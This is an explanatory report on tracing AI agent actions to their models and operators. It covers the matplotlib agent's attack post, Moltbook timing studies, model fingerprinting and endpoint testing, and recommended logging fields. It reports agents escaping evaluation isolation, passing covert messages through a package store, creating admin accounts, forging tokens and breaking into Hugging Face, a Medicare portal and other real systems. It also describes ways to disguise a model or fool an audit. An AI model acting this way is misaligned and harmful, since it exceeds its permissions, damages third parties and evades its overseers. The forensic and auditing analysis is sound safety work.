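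The 59 hours make it very unlikely that one person was typing throughout, but they are much weaker evidence about the operator's role in the blog post. He could have sent a single message in the eighth hour, or instructed the agent before the session to retaliate, without changing the rest of the pattern. Shambaugh himself wrote that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post.

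The agent's own statements did not help. In a later comment, it claimed that its operator had told it, but only after the incident, not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. It also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

In mid-February a man came forward anonymously as the operator. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his account. He said he had set up a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, and had told it to schedule its own checks of GitHub, find projects and submit code. He said his own messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." He denied having started the blog post or read it before publication. He said that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more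 professionally.

He also published the soul document. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God", tells it to have strong opinions and push back when necessary, and contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Shambaugh could easily see how such a file might lead to the post, and he believes the operator's account.

The operator's account is plausible, but his claim that he did not order the attack remains unverified, and he had an obvious reason to deny it. The personality file cannot show which messages he sent that day, though the session transcript could. The file may also have changed before he published it, and he has said that he does not know which model introduced or altered some of its lines, including "Don't stand down". He has not explained why he let the agent run for six more days.

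Shambaugh had suggested that anyone claiming to own the agent could prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a good test of who controls an account, but it would not have shown what that person had told the agent to do.

### Timing and human influence on Moltbook

Researchers have tried to answer the same question for thousands of agents at once. Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026, but people could easily take part. Within days its agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility towards humanity. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. One study of the forum, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026),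 acknowledges that it did not check whether all the accounts were non-human.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to look for human influence. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule called a heartbeat, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. Li reasons that an agent left alone will post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it will disturb the rhythm. He measures this with the coefficient of variation:

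coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval.

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One whose posts come 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours apart has the same mean interval but scores 1.3. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as influenced by humans, and leaves those in between unclassified.

His data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The method requires at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. It classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The autonomous and human-influenced groups make up only 2.7% and 9.6% of all the agents.

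The method measures the timing of posts, which can be irregular even when an agent wakes on a fixed schedule. An agent may wake every four hours and decide each time whether to post. If it posts on a random half of those occasions, its coefficient will be about 0.7, even though nobody prompted it. The coefficient would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted on more than three-quarters of those occasions.

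Interruptions have a larger effect. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole fourteen days, apart from one 48-hour gap at the outage, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced if the calculation included that gap. People can also disturb an agent's timing without influencing its posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes and restarted sessions by hand when they hit usage limits.

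*Form Without Function* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. It examined the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data and classed 99 of them as irregular. It took this as strong evidence of automation because the typical gap between their actions was under four minutes and often under one. The study included comments as well as posts, so its scores are not directly comparable with Li's. But the two interpretations of irregularity cannot both be right unless they also depend on how fast the account acts.

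Four accounts produced about 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The short gap is good evidence that the accounts shared a controller, though Li admits that their unusually varied comments count against a single operator. He treats regular timing here as a sign of a person's script, but elsewhere in the paper as a sign of an agent acting alone. Timing can reveal a schedule, but not whether a person or an agent decided what to publish on it.

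Li has no posts of known origin, so he relies on the outage to validate his method. Moltbook reset every agent's credentials, and he reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He infers that agents under human direction returned first. Elsewhere he says the share of autonomous agents was high in the days after the restart because they resumed before human operators did. These two accounts conflict. A person also had to reconnect each agent after the reset, so the first to return may have been those with the most attentive owners. The dates are inconsistent too. The stated shutdown and restart times are almost 68 hours apart, yet the data include comments from a day when the forum was supposedly offline.

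Li's best-known result is that none of six viral phenomena, including the religion and the anti-human manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the timing of only four of the originators, three as irregular and one as mixed. At the height of activity before the outage, only 9.2% of active authors counted as autonomous. Four authors drawn at random from such a population would include no autonomous ones about 68% of the time (0.908⁴), so the result would be likely even if human influence had nothing to do with going viral.

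Li also points out that these topics became rarer after the restart, the manifestos by a factor of seven. This is consistent with people having promoted them, but novelty also wears off, and the mix of users had changed. His evidence shows that much of Moltbook was open to human manipulation, but not who wrote a particular post. Li recommends experiments in which researchers know which agents a person has prompted. The agents in *Behavioral Determinants* would be suitable first subjects.

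### How an active fingerprint identifies a model

Identifying the model an agent runs on is a separate problem. Some of Shambaugh's readers tried to guess, and one concluded from the emotional tone of the writing that it was a Chinese open-source model. The operator later said he had rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

More systematic methods work best when the investigator can query the model. A fingerprint is a pattern in the output that identifies a model, and an active fingerprint comes from answers to queries chosen to reveal it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese developed such a method in *LLMmap* (2024) for applications whose underlying model is hidden.

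The investigator begins with a list of candidate models and looks for queries that they answer differently. Factual questions usually work poorly because good models agree on the answers. Questions about the model's origin, badly formed requests and requests on the edge of what developers allow often work better. Each model's answers must also stay similar when the operator's instructions change, or the query will identify the instructions instead of the model.

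Next, the investigator sends every query to every candidate many times, under different system prompts and sampling settings, and converts the answers into features. These can be simple, such as length, opening words and whether the model refused, or they can be embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style. The investigator then trains a classifier to identify the model from combinations of these features. Finally, the investigator sends the same queries to the unknown application, and the classifier picks the closest match.

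Several modest differences can add up to strong evidence, but only if the queries differ enough for their answers to be independent. Asking eight versions of the same question may provide little more evidence than asking it once.

A classifier that must choose from a list of models will always name one, even when the true model is not on the list. The usual remedy is to set a threshold for how closely a candidate must match, below which the classifier returns "unknown". A stricter threshold rejects more unlisted models, but also more listed models running under unusual prompts. Accuracy on listed models should therefore be reported together with how often the classifier mistakes an unlisted model for a listed one. The investigator should measure both on applications and prompts not used in training.

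### How a two-sample test checks an endpoint

A customer who pays for a particular model has an easier problem because there is only one candidate to check. The owner of an endpoint, the address to which customers send requests for a model, might quietly serve a smaller or compressed model to save money. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat detecting such a substitution as a two-sample problem, testing whether two sets of answers came from the same probability distribution.

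The auditor collects one set from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the endpoint, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The auditor then needs a function k that measures how similar two answers are. Let x and x′ be answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ answers from the endpoint. A common measure of the difference between the two sources is

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

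If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, so D should be close to zero. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a D at least as large as the original. An auditor who rejects every endpoint with a p-value below 5% will wrongly reject about one in twenty of those where the sources are the same.

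The number of answers an auditor needs depends on how much the two models' answers differ. For example, a prompt might ask for one of two words, with the trusted model picking the first 70% of the time and a substitute picking it 50% of the time. The auditor then needs about 90 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing the switch, with a 5% rate of false alarms. If the substitute picks the first word 65% of the time, as a lightly compressed copy might, the auditor needs about 1,400 from each. In practice the auditor would combine many prompts, which reduces the number of answers needed per prompt.

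A dishonest provider can exploit this by sending only a tenth of requests to the first substitute. The endpoint then picks the first word 68% of the time, and the auditor needs more than 8,000 answers from each source. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send those to the real model and everything else to the cheaper one.

A failed test shows that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference, but not why. The provider may have swapped the model, added a hidden system prompt, changed a sampling setting or introduced a software fault. A passed test does not prove that the endpoint matches the reference, since the two may differ on prompts the auditor did not try. Neither result identifies the model that answered. The auditor needs a fingerprint and a list of candidate models to do that.

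### What carries over to an incident

An investigator usually can't query the agent after an incident. Clark had a record of commands from an attacker who had already left, so he could not repeat a query fifty times or choose one that would distinguish two models. Because each command responded to that particular server, a fair comparison would require rebuilding the server and running every candidate agent on it many times. Even then, the eight sessions would not be independent samples, because they were steps in one attack. Hugging Face, which also saw only an intruder's actions, could not identify the model behind them.

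The matplotlib case was unusual because the agent read comments and replied, so outsiders could test it. According to commenters on Shambaugh's blog, people filled the agent's pages with a test string that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. A model from another company would have no reason to react, so an agent that fell silent after reading the string would probably have been running on Claude. One that carried on might have been using another model, or its scaffold might have removed the string or never fetched that page. The commenters also thought the string had caused chatbots to stop when Shambaugh asked them to research the affair. Because the operator rotated models, even a clear result would have identified only the model that read the string, which may not be the one that wrote the attack.

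The scaffold and the prompt also affect an agent's style, which makes the underlying model harder to identify. The instructions in MJ Rathbun's soul document were to be brief, have strong opinions and swear occasionally, all of which alter the features a classifier might use. The separators and shortened output in the Sysdig case may come from instructions that a scaffold gives to every model it runs, in which case they would be evidence about the scaffold. *Frame Entrepreneurs* suggests checking whether an account keeps a consistent style from post to post. Li found that authors on Moltbook did not develop consistent topics or styles as human users typically do. An investigator who can't recognise one agent from its posts will have trouble recognising the model that many agents share.

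An action that a model usually refuses is only weak evidence that the model was not used, unless the investigator knows how the attacker phrased the request. Refusals seem more robust than other features because developers train them into the model, but they still depend on phrasing. In the recovered logs, Codex declined some requests while Claude carried out most of the operation. However, the attacker gave the two agents different tasks and got much of Claude's help by presenting the work as an authorised test. A victim sees only the results of requests that succeeded.

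An outsider cannot include some models among the candidates because they have no reference answers for a model that is unreleased or that a company has fine-tuned (trained further) for private use. A classifier may also identify a model's family correctly but name the wrong member, since many models start from the same published weights and fine-tuning may leave most of their habits in place. If an answer has a 90% probability under the original and 85% under a derivative, the likelihood ratio between them is only 1.06. Models trained on another model's answers can also pick up its habits without sharing any weights.

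Finally, an attacker may disguise who or what acted. A person can add separators and tidy comments to make a script look like a model's work, and an agent can add typing errors to look like a person. An attacker can also have a second model rewrite every message before sending it. The Chinese comment in the Sysdig case proves little on its own, because it might reflect the model's training, the language of the operator's prompt or a wish to be taken for someone else. Someone auditing an endpoint may also be deceived, but can vary the questions and return the next day, while someone studying an old intrusion has only the evidence that the attacker left, deliberately or not. Cryptographic proof would establish which model ran, but the party that ran the model would have to provide it.

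Passive evidence is most useful when there are few candidates and someone holds matching records. If the software company in the clinic's case had only two model versions in service, it could run both in the same scaffold, on copies of the same account, and compare their commands with those the cloud host received. The clinic couldn't make this comparison itself because it has neither the scaffold nor the list of candidates.

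## How was the Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI's models?

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated part of the same event without realising that their investigations were related. Hugging Face could see what an intruder had done to its systems, while OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible. The companies connected the two investigations on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut the intruder out, by comparing a few credentials and names that appeared in both.

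### What Hugging Face could establish alone

An automated system at Hugging Face that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, which covers a talk by co-founder Thomas Wolf in November 2026, the security team first noticed many attempts to break in. Some looked clumsy, but the team soon ruled out an ordinary human attack because the attempts ran in parallel and used such unusual methods.

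Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on July 16. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had used its own AI agents to turn it into a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It concluded that "an autonomous agent framework" had carried out the campaign from many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Hugging Face had therefore correctly determined within days that the intruder was an AI rather than a person.

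Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a hosted model that someone had jailbroken, meaning tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Neither was right. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. Nobody had jailbroken it, because OpenAI itself had switched off the classifiers that screen for dangerous cyber activity.

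Both possibilities reasonably assumed that an attacker had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Neither allowed for agents escaping from a test, which is what had happened. The omission did little harm because Hugging Face described the model as unknown instead of choosing the likelier candidate. A fingerprint could not have identified an unreleased model anyway.

Tracing the traffic to its source, or the stored files to their owner, would have led an investigator to two customers whose systems the agents had misused. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that the agents ran the whole campaign from an outside sandbox they had taken over. The sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, who had left it open to the internet without a login. The agents also stored files in an account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization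 1, using a credential that someone had exposed publicly.

### What OpenAI had already seen

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but let them install software through Artifactory, a package store it ran on its own network. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI lists several earlier occasions when agents misused this store.

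In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and some used Artifactory to reach the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 4, heavy activity by agents made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that an unauthorised user had administrator control, took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. A day later, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and had reached the internet again.

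OpenAI had already traced at least one of these episodes to an evaluation before the Hugging Face intrusion. It knew what had caused the activity but did not recognize how serious it was. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. By then, OpenAI's own records of the intrusion were at least four days old, but nobody had searched them for signs of it.

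An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to connect the intrusion to its models, although the alert at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had detected unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems from accounts associated with Artifactory. Investigators linked the requests to an ExploitGym run whose agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

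Some of the agents active that day ran on a third model. It belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. These agents regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. If investigators had assumed that the same model was behind both the alert and the intrusion, they could have blamed the wrong model.

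### What each match added

While investigating the alert, OpenAI found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1. The file led to the account where the agents kept tools and stolen material. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from that account. On July 20, they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials and disable the old ones.

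Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them in response to the intrusion. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which follows a talk by OpenAI, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

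OpenAI writes more cautiously that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the incidents were the same. How much the match establishes depends on who else could have had those credentials. The agents held some that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, including 14 that one agent found in a single public dataset, and others that they had taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems. A second intruder could easily have found the exposed credentials, but would have had to break in to get the rest. OpenAI's account of the match does not make clear which kind the two matching credentials were.

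An exposed Hugging Face token in an OpenAI agent's records could also have come from an event other than the July intrusion, so a match could have identified the right operator but the wrong event. On May 26, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

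The Organization 1 account also connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by location and date. The agents had used the account from July 9 to July 13, the same days as the intrusion. Another attacker would have had to use the same stranger's account for storage, in the same week and for the same target. This is unlikely, but the account's login and some of the files the agents stored there were public, so another intruder could have found the account and the Hugging Face credentials together.

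The two matches were therefore not independent. Suppose that one in 1,000 other intruders would have used the account and one in 100 would have held the two credentials. Multiplying these figures gives a likelihood ratio of 100,000. But if every intruder who used the account also found the credentials in it, the ratio is only 1,000.

The hostname was the most specific of the three matches because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's own research environment, while the other two tied the intrusion only to places on the internet that OpenAI's agents had used. The one serious alternative left was that an outsider had broken into OpenAI and used the server to reach Hugging Face. An unauthorised administrator account, like the one responders had found on July 5, would also be consistent with that explanation. The transcripts ruled out an outside attacker because they contained the agents' plans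 and commands.

Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI on its own, since it had the hostname and the account name and could have asked Modal and Organization 1 for their records. But OpenAI could immediately recognise its own internal hostname, which might mean nothing to an outsider. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21. The matches had identified the operator, but not which of its many agents had acted or which models those agents used.

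### From the operator to the models

On July 27, Hugging Face published a reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The accompanying replay contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions begin at 02:28 UTC on July 9 and end almost 108 hours later, on July 13. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed.

Some of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. The company says, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that it reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs on the outside sandbox. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company combined these with its own logs. Because it had the sandbox logs, Hugging Face could describe what the agents did on July 9 and 10, before they entered its production systems. Most victims would not have had those logs.

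Even so, Hugging Face did not identify the model from the logs. Its log on July 16 already contained more than 17,000 events, so it was probably much the same as the one used for the later reconstruction. Yet the company still did not know whose agents were responsible for the intrusion.

Outsiders who found the agents' own files were in a similar position. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes how a threat-monitoring team found two public repositories that the agents had used to pass material around. The team recovered 510 of the 544 objects in them, including tool source code, command output and stolen files. The uploads covered about eight and a half hours of the campaign. The team could partly reconstruct the operation command by command, but its account of which models were involved matches what OpenAI had announced.

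The transcripts at OpenAI were much more informative. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study them at its offices for six days. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

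Hugging Face had noticed a swarm, but its reconstruction refers to "the agent". Counting agents from their commands is difficult because one agent can control many machines and many agents can share one tool. In this case, agents did share tools and credentials. One agent built a program that others could use to control the compromised servers remotely, and agents posted stolen credentials on the board for anyone to pick up.

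Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from other models. They relied on transcripts that OpenAI selected and supplied. They could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

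They checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps and some contained false entries. The check could not reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without writing on the board, or show whether OpenAI had labelled each transcript with the right model.

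The 95% figure is based on the number of agents, not the damage they did. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to the research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also got into Hugging Face's systems. One of them ran code on a production server by repeating a method another agent had already used. Two others used credentials for production systems to read rows from protected datasets.

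The figure also does not show that the research model was more inclined to attack, because OpenAI may have run far more agents on it. A better comparison would include only agents that had the opportunity to join the attack. OpenAI searched for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board and found 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore accounted for about 10% of the agents on the board and about 5% of those in the attack, so agents running on Sol may have been less likely to join once they had found the board. But both percentages are rough, and agents that started at different times had different chances to take part.

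### Corrections to the public account

Hugging Face revised its reconstruction after publishing it, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the changes by date. The most important change, on July 30, clarified that an unknown third party had deployed the harness on the outside sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a benchmark separate from ExploitGym. The harness accepted a kind of request that the genuine CyberGym software does not support. Hugging Face also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved, because OpenAI had run that test on its own infrastructure.

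Without these corrections, readers could have blamed the researchers behind either benchmark for running an unsafe service. A label in a log shows what somebody called a program, but not who wrote the program, whether anyone has modified it or who is running it.

In the same edit, Hugging Face weakened its claim about the data the agents had accessed. It had identified five customer datasets, and now wrote only that their names and files suggested a connection with benchmark challenges and solutions. It had first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues later found a different main motive in the transcripts. Hugging Face also corrected the duration, writing that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days but the agents were inside its infrastructure for only about two and a half.

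OpenAI also updated its report to say that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and that other incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations, were separate. Several AI developers and testers disclosed intrusions that summer, and people could easily have attributed them all to the same agents.

### Incidents that the victims had not noticed

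OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluation runs, starting from the transcripts and looking for effects that nobody had reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems.

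The six runs made up three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company, which happened to have the same name as a fictional target in the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python programs, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Irregular had supplied the test environments, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

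Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on July 27. When it published its findings three days later, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so some of the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months.

Even an organisation that did notice would have had little reason to suspect an AI model, because Claude had mostly used basic methods that human intruders also use, such as guessing weak passwords. PyPI's automatic defences caught the malicious package and removed it after about an hour. Removing it did not require identifying its author, and Anthropic traced the package to Claude only when it read the transcripts.

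The transcripts also identified the model in each incident and recorded what each one did when it saw signs that its target was real, details that could not be established from the effects. Anthropic chose to search cybersecurity evaluations with possible internet access, which was a sensible place to start after the OpenAI incident, but that sample would not have included agents doing ordinary office work or research.

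The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website was doing that kind of work, researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on June 19 in Canberra (June 18 in UTC).

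OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, almost two months later, after reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government 29 days after that, on September 10, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacked Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay, but also said that an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

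On September 15, Services Australia confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This made OpenAI's account more credible but did not independently show that OpenAI's agent had used the vulnerability, since anyone could have used it without an account or password. To confirm the agent's involvement, the agency would need its own logs from June or the supporting evidence that OpenAI offered in the email. In the passages that Information Age quotes, OpenAI describes the source only as "an OpenAI model", which identifies the operator and developer but not the model version.

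### How far these cases generalise

In all these cases, the effects alone were not enough to identify the model. Where investigators did identify it, they used the operator's records. These cases don't prove that a victim can never trace an agent to its operator.

The cases are also a biased sample. The public knows which models were involved because OpenAI and Anthropic kept transcripts, searched them and disclosed what they found. If an operator had kept no transcripts, or had said nothing, the victim might have recorded an ordinary intrusion by an unknown person, or nothing at all.

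California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, and that it had made only 27 of them public. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. These are allegations, but if the numbers are right, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents, some of which may not have affected anyone outside the company.

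## What must be recorded to link an action to a model, version and configuration?

Many operators keep far less than the full transcripts that OpenAI and Anthropic had. Suppose that in the clinic's case, the software company's investigator finds only one relevant line in the log, which shows that "support-agent" successfully called "delete_records" on the clinic's account at 02:14 on Saturday. That line identifies the tool that deleted the records, but not the session that called it, the weights that produced the call or what the agent had read beforehand.

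Answering those questions takes eleven kinds of information. The company has to save most of it while the agent is running, because prompts, memory and permissions can change from day to day.

| Field | What to store | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One code attached to every model call and tool call in a session | Which of the weekend's sessions sent the command? |
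| Model version | The exact version that answered, not only the name requested | Which weights chose to delete? |
| Assembled prompt | The full text the model received at each step | Did the words "duplicates only" reach the model? |
| Retrieved documents | Their text at the time | Did a help page recommend emptying the account first? |
| Memory | The notes loaded, and the run that wrote each one | Did an old note describe the account as closed? |
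| Tool definitions | The descriptions given to the model, and the version of the tool's code | Did the description explain what an empty filter does? |
| Permissions | The credential and everything it allowed | Would a narrower credential have blocked the command? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and similar values | Was deletion a likely choice under these settings or a rare one? |
| Tool calls and results | The exact arguments and the full reply, including errors | Did the agent ask to delete everything, or did the tool misread a narrower request? |
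| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and what each decided | Did the confirmation step approve the command, or had someone switched it off? |
| Delegation | Who asked for the work, and which agents passed it on | Did the request come from the clinic, an employee or another agent? |

Every request that leaves the company should also include the run identifier, so that the cloud host can store it with the command. Otherwise the company has to match its log to the host's by time and command text, which fails if two sessions send the same command at almost the same moment.

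A tool can report success after doing nothing, so its reply does not prove that it had an effect. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also record the tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. In the clinic's case, counting the records before and after the command would show whether it emptied the account or the account was already empty.

### A log of actions is not a log of inputs

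Companies have long kept audit logs, which list what each account did and when. For an ordinary program, an engineer can usually combine such a log with the source code to work out why the program acted. An agent's source code is much less informative, because the model chooses each action from the text it has just received. The probability of an action is

P(a | x, v, s),

where a is the action, x is the full text the model received, v is the model version and s stands for the sampling settings. An audit log contains only a. Even if the investigator knows v and s as well, the same version might delete the records every time after one input and almost never after another.

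The investigator could rebuild x from the clinic's request in the support system and the standing instructions in the company's files, but only if the scaffold passed everything on unchanged. If it shortened the conversation before step 14 and dropped the words "duplicates only", the support system would still contain the complete request. Only a copy of the text the scaffold sent to the model would reveal the omission. Even this copy may be incomplete, because the model's provider can add its own instructions that the operator never sees.

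Saving x at every step takes a lot of space because a scaffold usually resends the whole conversation each time. If a run starts with 6,000 tokens (pieces of text averaging about four characters) and grows by 1,500 at each step, the prompts total 1.41 million tokens over 40 steps but contain only about 65,000 tokens of distinct text. The company can instead save each new part of the conversation once, label it with a hash (a short code computed from the text) and store each prompt as a list of hashes. This takes roughly a twentieth of the space and loses nothing, as long as nobody deletes a part that an older prompt includes.

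### Why a model name may not fix a version

Customers can often request a model by a general name, which the provider can later redirect to different weights. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the example of a request for "gpt-4" answered by "gpt-4-0613". If the software company recorded only "gpt-4", and the provider redirected that name on Sunday, an investigator who tested "gpt-4" on Monday would test a different model from the one that ran on Saturday.

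An update can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its public name. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became excessively flattering. If a log records only "GPT-4o", a reader cannot tell from that entry whether the run came before or after the update. The time of the run may help identify the version if the provider publishes a dated list of changes, but not if it introduces the new version gradually.

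An operator can avoid most of this uncertainty by pinning, which means requesting one dated version instead of the general name. It should still log the returned name, because a fallback setting in the scaffold might have sent the request to another model. An operator that runs the weights on its own machines can record a hash of the weight files, which is stronger evidence than any name. When a provider hosts the model, the operator has to rely on the provider to report the name accurately, and the name may not change when the provider alters the serving system or the filters around the model.

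The recorded provider may also differ from the company that supplied the model. OpenTelemetry warns that this can happen because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format. The server's address can help identify the supplier.

Other recorded fields can also refer to text that has since changed. A prompt's name doesn't establish what the prompt said, because staff may have edited it after the incident. For retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the company has since corrected a misleading help page, an investigator who follows the identifier will find the corrected page. The company needs to keep either the original text or a hash that points to a saved copy.

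### When many agents share one credential

A credential is often the only identifying information that an outside system receives. If several agents share one, that system cannot tell them apart.

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package store Artifactory. The agents used this credential to leave their first messages there, without any hacking. Even if Artifactory had recorded the correct credential for every message, the credential would not have shown which agent wrote it. Investigators later identified the agents from the transcripts.

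OpenAI's controls were meant to reduce several risks, including poor attribution of a model's network actions, so the company knew about the general problem. It removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after agents had used it to obtain administrator rights. By July 20, agents had created 22 administrator accounts of their own, which responders then deleted.

An agent's actions can also be mistaken for those of a person whose account it uses. If the clinic's receptionist connects an assistant to the booking system with her own password, the system will record everything the assistant does under her name. If the assistant deletes records, the log will look the same as if she had deleted them herself. An agent can also take over an identity that nobody gave it. On July 12, one of OpenAI's agents forged an access token with signing material from Hugging Face's production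 systems and used it to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. A log that identified visitors by their tokens might have recorded the agent as an authorised visitor.

### Agent identifiers

Each agent could be given its own identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to selected outputs of an agent, such as purchases it makes for a user. An identifier might show only that some agent was involved, or link the action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Further details would go in an "agent card".

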